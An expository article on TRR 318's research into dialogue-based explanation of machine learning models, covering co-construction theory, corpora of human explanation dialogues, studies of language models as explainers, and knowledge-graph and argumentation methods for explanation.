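# Dialogue-based explanation of machine learning models in TRR 318 Constructing Explainability

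## 2021 to 2023: the idea of explaining a model through conversation

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a branch of computer science, try to make the output of machine learning models understandable to people. Most XAI methods produce a single chart, score or sentence about a prediction. In dialogue-based explanation, the user asks the system about the prediction, gets an answer, and decides what to ask next. The German research centre TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", which Paderborn and Bielefeld universities have run since July 2021, studies how these conversations work and how to build machines that can take part in them.

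A refused loan shows what is at issue. A woman applies to her bank for 15,000 euros. She earns 2,400 euros a month, has spent two years in her current job and is still paying off a car. The bank's model puts her risk of default too high, and the bank turns her down. If it sends her a letter with one fixed reason and no way to query it, she has received a one-shot explanation. Her own question may be a different one. Computer scientists have developed separate methods for separate questions, and four of them matter here, because B01, the TRR 318 project on explaining models through dialogue, later built its system around them. (The figures in the sample answers are illustrative.)

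She may ask what counted against her. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed this one prediction up or down. LIME computes these scores by making many slightly altered copies of her application, running them through the model and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. The copies closest to the real application count most in the fit, and the weights in the sum are the scores. She might get the answer: "Your car loan counted most against you. Your short time in the job also counted against you a little, and your income counted slightly in your favour."

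A loan applicant who asks what would have got her the loan needs a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The DiCE method searches for several such changes at once, favoring small ones that differ from each other. In *What happens when artificial intelligence engages in dialogue?*, an article for Bielefeld University, Berentzen gives the example of a bank that would have agreed to the loan if the applicant were not already paying off a car.

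An anchor is a set of conditions that almost always keep the prediction the same while they hold. The algorithm adds conditions one at a time and tests them on altered applications until the prediction stays the same in, say, 95 percent of cases. An anchor might read, "When an applicant is paying off a car and has been in the job for less than three years, the model rejects the application at least 95 times in 100." A ceteris paribus explanation (Latin for "other things equal") reports what happens when one attribute changes and all others stay fixed, for example, "At 3,000 euros a month, your estimated risk would fall from 31 to 27 percent, and the model would still reject your application." The applicant chooses the change, which may not affect the decision, whereas a counterfactual search looks only for changes that reverse it.

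Each of these answers is incomplete. Berentzen notes that a refusal can come from an interaction between variables, and LIME's weighted sum has no term for interactions. If the car loan matters only because the job is new, the two scores will not show this, but the anchor will at least show the two conditions together. Someone who can move between the four answers is better off than someone who can see only one.

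### The argument against the fixed explanation

The theory behind TRR 318 predates the centre. In *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2020), Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues argued that XAI researchers had misunderstood what explaining is. All twenty authors went on to lead projects in TRR 318, so the paper also serves as the centre's founding programme. Their argument drew on Sokol and Flach's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), which had concluded that no existing method could satisfy everyone who might need an explanation.

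The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists work from the 1970s onwards that treats explaining as a dialogue, and finds broad agreement on this idea across disciplines. But Sokol and Flach observed that two-way conversations in which the person could shape the explanation were rare in practice. Rohlfing and colleagues added an account of why the conversation matters.

They first object to the habit of treating an explanation as complete once it accurately describes the system. Doing so assumes that the thing to be explained (the explanandum) exists before anyone asks about it, that supplying information produces understanding, and that understanding enables the person to act. If that were so, it would not matter who received the explanation. But the refused applicant wants to know whether to try again once she has paid off the car, while an auditor of the same refusal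 may want to know whether the model treats some group unfairly. An accurate list of weights could help the auditor without telling the applicant whether to reapply.

Rohlfing and colleagues think it is not enough to personalise an explanation by matching it to a record of the user's expertise, role and preferences, because that record describes the user at the start and the user's understanding changes along the way. The user's question changes too. In their example, a deep-learning system recommends an unusual combination of further training to a job seeker. The job seeker might want a justification in order to dispute the advice, or might want to know what to do next, and may have a new question after learning more about the proposed field. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore call the explanandum, the thing to be explained, a "moving target".

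Their alternative is co-construction, in which explainer and explainee shape both the explanation and what is being explained, turn by turn. It relies on two mechanisms, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the other person has understood. Scaffolding means giving support just above the learner's current ability and withdrawing it as the learner improves. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks.

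The paper puts this into a simple formal scheme. At time *t* the explainee has some understanding, C_EE[t]. The explainer cannot observe it and infers an estimate, M_ER(C_EE[t]), from what the explainee says and does. The explainer also has a goal, G_ER[t], which is what the explainee ought to understand. The difference between the two, Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])), guides the explainer's next step. Suppose the applicant hears that her application was rejected because of the car loan and replies that she will have paid it off by March. Her reply shows that she understands the reason, so the explainer raises the estimate. The goal also changes, because she now needs to know whether an application in April would succeed. A letter could not adapt to her reply in this way. The paper leaves the question of how a machine should compute the estimate or the difference to later research.

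They also place each conversation within a social practice, a familiar routine with roles and expectations. A bank customer and a bank's risk officer, for example, expect different things from an explanation of the same score. The linguist Morek had divided explaining into five tasks: establishing that the topic is relevant, settling what needs explaining, laying out the relations, closing, and moving on to other talk. Most XAI methods address only the third. The authors acknowledge that the formal scheme does not yet cover social practices.

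The argument holds only if the explainee can signal what is unclear, the machine can read those signals, and what holds between two people also holds between a person and a program. Signalling what is unclear is hard for someone who knows nothing about the model. The most striking evidence in the paper comes from Clark and Krych, who found that pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Their study used a joint task between humans, with no machine to explain. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that such findings need checking for explanatory dialogue, and that they lack evidence on which kinds of scaffolding work there.

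Several results would count against the theory. If people who read a fixed explanation could predict or judge a model's decisions as well as people who had questioned it, co-construction would add effort without improving understanding. If questioning helped only because it gave people more information, a longer fixed explanation would work as well. And if a system that tracked the user's understanding did no better than one that only answered questions, the tracking would be unnecessary.

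Early tests outside TRR 318 gave mixed results. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) found that people who discussed static explanations of a neural network with a human expert understood them better than people who only read about them. This supports the value of conversation, but the partner was a skilled person, not a machine. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people made decisions with an AI's help and could explore its explanations interactively. They found the interactive version more useful, but their decisions improved little. People can evidently like an explanation without gaining much from it, so a fair test of co-construction has to measure how much they gain.

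### TRR 318 and its two lines of work

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds TRR 318 as a "Transregio", a centre shared by universities in different places. Its spokesperson is Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn, and her deputy is Philipp Cimiano, a computer scientist at Bielefeld. According to the centre's brochure, *Constructing Explainability* (2025), the first funding phase ran from July 2021 to December 2025 with 20 projects and 22 project leaders. The projects cover three areas: the process of explaining, explanation as a social practice, and the computation of explanations. A second phase, which runs until mid-2029, focuses on the context in which people need explanations.

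B01 belongs to the area on social practice. Its original plan, in DFG's *A dialog-based approach to explaining machine learning models*, was to develop a question-and-answer protocol with people in one socially important domain (health, insurance or policing). The protocol was to be generic, so that developers could later fill it in for other domains. It would centre on counterfactual questions, which help a user see how a classifier's inputs relate to its outputs. Such questions suit the refused applicant well, since she can act on the answer to "what if I had no car loan?" without knowing how the model works internally.

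According to Berentzen's article, the team planned to start with radiology, working with a hospital in Bielefeld, and expected the system to answer doctors and nurses differently. Doctors might ask it to mark the brain region a recommendation was based on, or to find images of similar tumours that had received the same treatment. The project later turned to predictive policing, the domain named in DFG's *A dialog-based approach to explaining machine-learning models*, and continues in the second phase.

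Cimiano led B01 from the start with the Bielefeld sociologist Elena Esposito and Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, a Paderborn computer scientist who left the project's leadership in December 2025. The computational linguist Henning Wachsmuth's work on explanation dialogues belongs to a separate project, INF, which he and Cimiano headed until December 2025. According to TRR 318's *Project INF*, the INF team set out in the first phase to measure what makes an explanation succeed, starting from natural explanations such as dialogues in internet forums.

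INF still exists, but it now focuses mainly on giving the centre's researchers access to data and software. The DFG lists it from January 2026 under the title *Retrieval-augmented information provision*, with Ngonga Ngomo as its head. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* lists Rohlfing as a second principal investigator. The interest in explanation dialogues has moved to a new project, C07, in which Ngonga Ngomo and Wachsmuth together study how to make large language models build explanations with their users, according to TRR 318's *Project C07*.

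The two lines of work are worth reading together partly because of that partnership and because Cimiano helped lead both, but mainly because both bear on the founding theory. The theory claims that good explainers monitor and scaffold, and that machines should do the same. INF's dialogue corpora provide evidence about how people explain things to each other. B01's system and its tests on lay users and police analysts provide evidence about whether a machine that answers questions helps people understand a model better. Evidence against either claim would damage the theory, which neither project could have tested alone.

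### Explaining without transparency

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, rejects the assumption, common among XAI researchers, that a model must be transparent to be explainable. This assumption leads them to see a trade-off in which a model must become simpler, and perhaps worse, before anyone can explain it. For Esposito, transparency is a passive property, which a system has if someone with enough skill can look inside and follow what it does. Explainability is something a system does, by giving its users material from which they can make sense of a result. A bank's model might therefore be too complicated to be transparent and still be explainable, in conversation or otherwise.

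Esposito bases this argument on how people explain themselves, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never transfers thoughts between people. Instead, each person builds their own understanding from what the other says. A bank clerk who refuses a request, for example, decides first and then gives reasons in words that fit the customer's question. The customer doesn't learn what the clerk's neurons did, or ask to. Esposito calls such reasons reformulations and considers them successful if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. On this view, it is a double standard to accept a reformulation from a person but demand the inner process from a machine. Methods that explain a model after the fact already do what the clerk does, without changing the model's performance.

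This fits European data protection law, which gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs reasons that bear on her case, but she does not need to see a million parameters.

But a satisfying answer may misdescribe the model. Esposito acknowledges that the information in an explanation will usually differ from what the machine used, and treats this as normal. It could be serious for the applicant, who may spend a year fixing something that hardly mattered if LIME's weighted sum fits the model badly around her application. One practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) had a similar concern, saying, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation". The interviewees were eager for dialogue, and many of the follow-up questions they wanted to ask were about whether the explanation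 was accurate.

Esposito comes closest to a reply by narrowing the claim. A successful explanation means only that users can make sense of what the machine communicates, not that they will use the result well: "Explainable AI gives no guarantee for Responsible AI". This is candid, but it does not resolve the difficulty, because Esposito also says that explanations should give users a form of control. A customer who argues fluently against the wrong reason can respond, object and elaborate without gaining any control. The comparison with the clerk does not help much either, since people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable too.

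B01's preference for counterfactual questions offers a better defence than the one Esposito gives. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual answer by deleting the car loan from the application and running the model again. Ceteris paribus answers can be checked the same way, whereas a LIME score is an approximation and an anchor is an estimate from samples. Even a true counterfactual can mislead if others are left out. If a different postcode would also have secured the loan, a bank that mentions only the car loan has hidden the more troubling fact. A user who can ask follow-up questions has some protection against this, provided she thinks to ask about her postcode.

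## 2022 to 2025: how people explain, and whether language models do the same

Co-construction is partly a claim about what people already do when they explain things to each other. To test it, researchers need records of explanations in which each person speaks several times. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) looked for such records for the INF project but found only collections of single answers and question-and-answer pairs. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* presents their own corpus, labelled so that anyone can count how often each person asks, explains and checks.

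### Experts explaining on camera

The dialogues come from "5 Levels", a video series by the magazine Wired. In each video, an expert explains one topic to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Wachsmuth and Alshomary used 13 videos, on topics from origami to black holes, with 65 dialogues and 1,550 turns in total. The expert and the topic stay the same within a video, so differences between its five dialogues mostly reflect who the expert is talking to.

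Five freelance annotators gave every turn three labels. First, they marked whether the turn was about the main topic, a subtopic, a related topic, or something else. Second, they assigned one of ten dialogue acts, which describe what the turn does in the conversation: check questions, what/how questions, and other questions; confirming, disconfirming, and other answers; agreeing, disagreeing, and informing statements; and a category for everything else. Third, they assigned one of ten explanation moves, which describe what the turn does for the explanation.

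The video on blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records of transactions, shows how the labels work. The political scientist Bettina Warburg tells a child that they will talk about blockchain, and the child asks about the word. Wachsmuth and Alshomary call this a request for an explanation, and by their definitions it is also a what/how question on the main topic. Warburg replies that blockchain is a way to trade and asks if the child knows what trade is. This turn tests prior knowledge through a check question. According to the subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for language learners, the child answers that trade is "when you give up most of what you want". Here the explainee is providing an explanation. Warburg agrees that this sometimes happens, then explains that with blockchain the child could trade with any kid in the world.

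In the turn where she asks about trade, Warburg praises the child's question, begins an explanation and then tests what the child knows, but annotators had to give each turn the one label that fitted best. The counts below therefore leave out much of what happens inside long turns.

| Explanation move | Explainers' turns | Explainees' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an explanation | 51.8% | 35.5% |
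| Provide feedback, for instance by correcting an error | 7.7% | 29.5% |
| Test prior knowledge | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Signal understanding | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Request an explanation | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Test understanding | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Provide extra information | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Signal non-understanding | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Provide an assessment, by rephrasing or hinting | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Other | 4.1% | 3.6% |

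Explainees explain something in more than a third of their turns, which fits the idea that both parties build the explanation. But the figure covers all five levels, and some explainees know the subject well. Warburg asks her colleague for a technical definition of blockchain, for example, and the colleague gives one for the camera. This definition and a child's guess at the meaning of trade both count as explanations by an explainee, although they are quite different.

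The explainers seem to monitor explainees as the founding theory describes. In about one turn in five, they test what the explainee already knew or has just understood. Explainees rarely volunteer that they are lost, signalling non-understanding in 16 of their 760 turns. If that holds outside a studio, an explainer who waits for people to admit confusion will miss most of it.

The conversations also change with the explainee's level of expertise. Related topics take up 8.4 percent of turns with children and 30.9 percent with colleagues. Warburg stays close to blockchain and trade with the child, but also discusses power grids, electric cars and supply chains with her colleague. As expertise grows, informing statements rise from 34.0 to 52.9 percent and check questions become less common. Requests for explanations are about equally common at every level.

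This is clear evidence that explainers adapt to the person in front of them, as Wachsmuth and Alshomary conclude, but it is weaker evidence of co-construction. The experts knew before each conversation whether they would meet a child or a graduate student, and were expected, as part of the series' format, to pitch the topic accordingly. Comparing levels therefore cannot separate adaptation during the conversation from tailoring to a known profile, which Rohlfing and colleagues thought insufficient.

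### How reliable the labels are

Wachsmuth and Alshomary measured agreement between the annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two annotators would agree 20 percent of the time by chance and actually agree 60 percent of the time, kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5. The five annotators reached 0.35 for topics, 0.49 for dialogue acts and 0.43 for explanation moves. These values are moderate, as is usual for subjective labels on short texts. Wachsmuth and Alshomary combined the five votes into one label per turn, giving more weight to annotators who tended to agree with the others.

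They also trained versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to assign the labels automatically, and scored them with macro F1. For a single label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct with the share of turns that should have the label that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best version, which took earlier turns into account, scored 0.52 for topics, 0.47 for acts and 0.43 for moves. It scored 0.87 on informing statements but never correctly identified a disagreeing statement, of which the corpus has only 12. No version scored above 0.34 on signals of understanding and non-understanding, the labels a machine would need most to monitor understanding.

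Those scores are now out of date. Anagnostopoulou, Alshomary and colleagues (2025) have since published ReWIRED, a larger corpus in which education experts marked teaching acts within turns. In *Human- and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues*, they report that large language models labelled these acts poorly after seeing only a few examples, but very well after further training on labelled data.

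Better labelling would not remove the limits of the source. Wachsmuth and Alshomary acknowledge that sixty-five dialogues are few. The explainers are experts who agreed to perform, and Wired cut the videos, though Wachsmuth and Alshomary assume that the cuts mainly removed pauses. The most serious limit for the theory is that nobody tested the explainees afterwards. The corpus records what skilled explainers do, but there is no way to tell which parts of it help. In the subtitles, for example, the conversation with the child ends on Warburg's explanation that blockchain lets people trade without a shop and without knowing each other, and nobody checked whether the child could repeat any of this.

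### Explanations that fail

For *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) wanted explanations of mixed quality, so they collected 399 dialogues from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People there ask for simple explanations and strangers reply. Each dialogue is between an asker and one explainer. The dialogues were posted from 2019 to 2021, cover 204 questions and average 8.7 turns. Three annotators labelled each turn with the Wired scheme and scored each dialogue from 1 (no visible understanding) to 5 (a fully satisfactory explanation). About a quarter of the dialogues scored 1 and another quarter scored 5.

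Explainers on Reddit check what the other person knows and understands much less often than the experts in the Wired videos do. Tests of prior knowledge make up 0.5 percent of all turns on Reddit, compared with 7.2 percent in the Wired corpus, and tests of understanding make up 0.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent. Disagreeing statements account for about 13 percent of turns on Reddit but are almost absent from the Wired videos.

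Disagreement was also the clearest sign of failure. Of all disagreeing statements, 59 percent came from the lowest-scoring dialogues, which contain roughly 29 percent of all turns, and 2 percent came from the highest-scoring ones. Signals of non-understanding followed a similar pattern, with 53 percent in the lowest group and 7 percent in the highest. Agreeing statements showed the opposite pattern, with 35 percent in the highest group and 17 percent in the lowest.

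A bigger problem for the theory is that monitoring was associated with bad explanations. Dialogues scored 1 contained 53 percent of the turns that tested understanding and 59 percent of those that tested prior knowledge. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that Reddit explainers only start checking once an explanation has already gone wrong, which is plausible. But the whole corpus had only 17 turns of each kind, far too few to support a conclusion either way.

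The annotators judged understanding from the same text they were labelling, so an asker who disagrees or says "I don't get it" almost automatically lowers the score. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are guesses at what the asker understood. An asker who writes a polite thank-you may have understood nothing. The collection also excludes exchanges shorter than six turns, including those in which a single good answer was enough, so it cannot show whether dialogue was needed.

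Alshomary and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict the scores. They measured root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical miss in points on the five-point scale, with large misses counting more. Always guessing the average score gave an error of 1.60. A model given only the text had an error of 1.42, and adding automatically predicted labels for topic, act and move lowered it to 1.28. But a different model reached 1.34 from the text alone, so the labels improved on the best text-only result by only 0.06.

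The order of turns may matter as well as their number. Fourteen Reddit dialogues had exactly three rounds of a question and an informing reply, and twelve of them scored 4 or 5. Six others went on for a fourth round, and none scored above 3. These samples are tiny, but they suggest treating an explanation as a structured process.

In *Modeling Explanations as Processes*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues (2024) relabelled the Wired dialogues with a finer set of 20 moves, including analogies, elaborations and definition questions. They labelled stretches of text within a turn, so Warburg's reply to the child can count as both an explanation and a test. They then represented each speaker as a vector, a list with one number per move, and used these vectors to predict how expert an explainee is and to measure how similar two speakers are. They also looked for recurring patterns in how the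 two sides take turns. In *A model of factors contributing to the success of dialogical explanations*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano (2024) applied the approach to 362 Reddit dialogues, correlated moves with rated success, and built a conceptual model of what contributes to that success.

### Language models as explainers

Wachsmuth and Alshomary hoped their corpus would help machines mimic human explainers. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024) gave reason to doubt that human experts were the right example to follow. The study took Wired conversations with college students on 11 topics and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write its own versions of the expert's next turn. Three annotators ranked these against the expert's actual words. GPT-4's plain reply came first in 49 percent of rankings, its reply following a prescribed sequence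 of moves in 33 percent, and the expert's in 18 percent.

The annotators agreed with each other only weakly, and they were comparing written prose with transcribed speech. They were also not part of the conversation, and a reply that reads well to an outsider might not help the student it is addressed to. GPT-4 never had to respond to what the student would have said next.

For *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had people talk live with one model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. There were three topics: the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes and the human sleep cycle. Of the 300 participants, 277 remained after filtering. Each talked to the model for up to 15 minutes. In the base condition, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer.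 In the enhanced condition, they also instructed it to monitor and scaffold, and defined both terms.

With the longer instructions, the model tested prior knowledge and asked check questions more often, and people sent more messages (9.3 on average against 8.2) and explained more themselves. The counts of moves are rough because Fichtel and colleagues labelled the turns automatically with the method from the Reddit study, but participants also rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5 against 3.7).

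None of this made a measurable difference to what people learned:

| Measure | Base | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding after (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers on 14 factual statements, after | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on 5 applied questions, after | 67.0% | 69.5% |

People in both conditions felt that they understood the topic much better afterwards. Fichtel and colleagues gave the factual and applied tests only at the end, to avoid giving away the questions, so we don't know how much people's understanding actually improved. The factual test asked people to agree or disagree with statements, so guessing alone would score about 50 percent. Because no group simply read a text, the experiment also does not show whether conversation works better than a fixed explanation.

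The result does bear on whether tracking a person's understanding adds anything to answering their questions, and on average tracking added nothing here. A defender of co-construction can reply that the model asked the right questions but used the answers poorly, and there is some evidence for that. Fichtel and colleagues compared the model's explanations before and after a participant signalled non-understanding, using a readability index based on sentence length and long words. The text became about 15 percent simpler for sleep and 14 percent simpler for black holes, but 38 percent more complex for Quarto. Only 14 dialogues contained such a signal, and the results varied widely within each topic. Simpler wording is also just one way to scaffold. An example position may help a confused Quarto player more, even if the sentences are long.

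In the enhanced condition, more people scored very well on the factual test and more scored badly. Fichtel and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that reached only some participants, which the averages may hide. However, the study did not test participants beforehand, so differences in prior knowledge could also have produced the spread. People who explained more themselves scored somewhat higher, though the correlation was weak (0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1). This matches older research on learning by self-explanation, but people who already understand a topic also find it easier to explain.

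Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and far stronger models now exist, so its clumsy scaffolding is weak evidence of what a current model would do. No one seems to have published a repetition with a newer model. The closest recent evidence comes from tutoring. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of language models as tutors and concluded that these tutors can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure the gain. They found much less evidence that the tutors adapt to the learner's state, and even less that the learning lasts or transfers to new problems.

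Fichtel and colleagues relied on instructions alone, whereas Project C07 will train models to monitor and scaffold. According to Paderborn University, the models will learn to track the state of the dialogue as they explain, and will use it to decide what further knowledge to retrieve. The tracked state is one candidate for the estimate of understanding in Rohlfing and colleagues' formal scheme, and the project has until June 2029 to test whether this works.

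## 2022 to 2025: explanations from knowledge graphs and formal argumentation

Ngonga Ngomo, then one of B01's leaders, and DICE, his research group in Paderborn, worked on methods that produce short logical statements as answers. A computer can compare such a statement with the data, and a person can read it and object to one part of it. This makes the answers easier to check than the language model's fluent explanations of black holes in Fichtel and colleagues' experiment, where participants had no quick way to check a sentence they doubted.

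### Describing a group in logic

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for things, such as people, loans or chemical compounds, and its links stand for relations between them, as in "applicant 7 repays loan 12". An ontology adds general rules, for example that every car loan is a loan.

A class expression states the conditions that define a group of things in the graph. In *ROCES*, a 2024 paper on learning such expressions, Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues describe penguins as birds that can swim, or animals that have wings and cannot fly. In logical notation this is (Bird ⊓ CanSwim) ⊔ (Animal ⊓ HasWings ⊓ ¬CanFly), where ⊓ means "and", ⊔ means "or" and ¬ means "not". They point out that ostriches also fit this description, and that a limit on weight or leg length could exclude them. A reader can see which part of the expression includes ostriches and ask for a stricter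 condition.

In class expression learning, a program receives a knowledge base K with positive and negative examples and looks for an expression C that fits every positive example and no negative one, where C fits an example e if K entails C(e). Perfect separation is often impossible, so programs choose the expression with the best score on a measure such as F1 (*Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, 2026).

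Suppose a graph contains five loan applicants whom a bank refused and five whom it accepted. The refused applicants are the positive examples. A program proposes ∃repays.CarLoan, meaning "anyone repaying at least one car loan". This description fits four of the refused applicants and one of the accepted ones.

- Precision is the share of fitting applicants whom the bank refused: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.
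- Recall is the share of refused applicants who fit: 4 / 5 = 0.8.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

An auditor could now ask about the exceptions, namely the accepted applicant with a car loan and the refused applicant without one.

The expression describes whom the bank refused, not how the bank's model reached its decisions. Kouagou and colleagues call a class expression a "white-box model", meaning a classifier that people can read. To explain an existing model, someone could use that model's decisions as the examples, and the expression would then be a readable imitation of the model. Even a perfect F1 score would not prove that the model used the same conditions. If people with car loans mostly live in the same few postcodes, the model may have relied on the postcode instead.

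### Predicting the expression instead of searching for it

Most programs for this task search for an expression, typically by starting with one that fits everything, making it more specific step by step, and testing the candidates against the graph. There are infinitely many possible expressions, and the program starts from scratch with every new set of examples. A search can therefore take minutes, which is too long for a conversation.

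*Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021), by Kouagou, Demir, Stefan Heindorf and Ngonga Ngomo, treats the problem as translating a set of examples into a formula. It was published at a conference in 2023. The method, NCES, first turns each individual in the graph into a list of numbers that reflects its relations to others. A neural network takes the lists for the positive and negative examples as input and, for each position in the formula, scores every available symbol, including class names, relation names, logical signs and brackets. The program picks the highest-scoring symbol at each position, so it writes the whole formula in one pass.

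To create training data from each graph, the team generated thousands of expressions and computed which individuals fitted each one. They then trained the network to recover an expression from samples of individuals that did and did not fit it. The network must be trained separately for each new graph, which took between a few minutes and about 75 minutes.

They tested NCES on two graphs about chemical compounds (Carcinogenesis and Mutagenesis), one about the New Testament (Semantic Bible) and one about European history (Vicodi). In the preprint, a combination of three networks reached an average F1 of 0.96 on Carcinogenesis and 0.95 on Vicodi, the two largest graphs, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for the best search programs. Search did better on Mutagenesis (0.96 against 0.91) and Semantic Bible (0.95 against 0.82), though there were only 22 and 26 test problems for these graphs. NCES took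 0.3 seconds or less, while the search programs' average times ranged from 14 seconds to about an hour.

In one Carcinogenesis problem, the target was Iodine ⊔ ∃inBond.(Carbon-17 ⊔ Fluorine), which means "iodine, or anything in a bond with carbon-17 or fluorine". The search program CELOE returned only "not hydrogen", with an F1 of 0.04. Two of the networks combined found the exact target. A single network returned Fluorine-92 in place of Fluorine, and the search program EvoLearner returned Iodine-95 in place of Iodine, yet both of these answers also had a perfect F1. The question "why this group?" may therefore have several correct answers that F1 cannot distinguish.

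NCES also needed many examples, whereas people in a conversation usually point to a few. Kouagou and colleagues traced this weakness to training on example sets of a fixed maximum size. Their method, ROCES, trains the network to recover the full expression from a random subset of the examples, which is redrawn at each step and is usually small. With four possible subset sizes, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the smallest size is drawn 48 percent of the time and the largest 12 percent.

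The table gives average F1 over 100 problems per graph, with 16 examples per problem. NCES2 is a 2023 successor to NCES that can also express counts and numerical limits.

| Graph | ROCES | NCES2 | Best search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Vicodi | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Mutagenesis | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Semantic Bible | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

ROCES did much better than NCES2 on all four graphs, but it beat the search programs only on the two large ones, which also provide the most training data. With the full sets of examples, a search program was best on three of the four graphs, and NCES2 did better than ROCES on two. ROCES remained faster than the search programs, answering within a tenth of a second while they took between 12 seconds and five minutes.

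The test problems were also easier than real ones because the researchers generated them from known expressions, so an exact answer always existed. A bank's refusals, by contrast, may have no neat description. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (2026), which develops a rival method with theoretical guarantees about how well its answers generalise, concludes that the field needs new benchmarks.

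### Arguments and contradictory records

A class expression gives the conditions for belonging to a group, but no reasons for or against a claim. For that, members of the Paderborn group used argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Suppose the bank's file on one of the refused applicants with a car loan contains four:

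- A: According to the applicant, her car loan ends in March.
- B: According to a credit register, her car loan runs for two more years.
- C: She can afford the new instalments from April.
- D: She earns 2,400 euros a month.

A and B attack each other because they cannot both be true. B also attacks C, and nothing attacks D.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends a member if it attacks everything that attacks that member. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it. Here the preferred sets are {A, C, D} and {B, D}, and each is a consistent way to read the file. In {A, C, D}, A attacks B and so defends both itself and C. In {B, D}, B defends itself by attacking A.

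D belongs to both sets, so the bank can accept it however the dispute ends. A, B and C each belong to only one. Fichte, Fröhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Facets in Argumentation*, call an argument a facet if it belongs to some accepted sets but not all. They also define how significant a decision about a facet is:

significance = (facets before the decision − facets after it) / facets before the decision

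If the bank accepts A, it must also accept C and reject B. That leaves none of the three facets open, so the significance is (3 − 0) / 3 = 1. The paper's own example, about what to have for breakfast, has six facets. Choosing something sweet settles all six, so its significance is also 1. Ruling out something sweet leaves two open, for a significance of (6 − 2) / 6 = 2/3. A dialogue system could use these values to decide what to ask the user first.

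Facets are useful in practice because a program can find them without listing every accepted set. Fichte and colleagues tested this on 326 frameworks from a 2019 competition, with a limit of one minute each. For 128 of them, the program that listed admissible sets ran out of time after finding 189 million on average. Finding the facets of those frameworks took half a second on average. Under a stricter definition of acceptance (stable sets), finding facets was no faster than listing the accepted sets, because most frameworks had few of them.

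Contradictory databases pose a similar problem. In *Dung's Argumentation Framework*, Mahmood, Hecher and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) use a six-row timetable as an example. Under one rule, a tutor can be in only one room at a time, but two rows put Alice in different rooms in the same slot, and two others do the same to Bob. Under a second rule, every course advisor must also be a tutor, but one of Carol's two rows names Dave, who is not a tutor. A repair is a selection of rows that obeys the rules, and it is maximal if no other row can be added without breaking them. This timetable has four maximal repairs, each of which keeps one of Alice's rows, one of Bob's and the row for Carol that does not mention Dave.

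*Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (2023) had already shown how to treat each row of a table as an argument so that the maximal repairs match the preferred sets. Mahmood and colleagues proved the converse, that any argumentation framework can be turned into a table with rules of these two types so that the preferred sets match the maximal repairs. A framework with n arguments gives a table with n rows and 3(n + 1) columns, so the bank's four arguments would need 4 rows and 15 columns.

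This theoretical result about what the two formalisms can express also suggests how to answer questions from unreliable records. Alice's two rows behave like facets, because each appears in some maximal repairs but not others. If asked where Alice teaches, a system could report that the records disagree. It could state Carol's room without qualification, since that row appears in every maximal repair.

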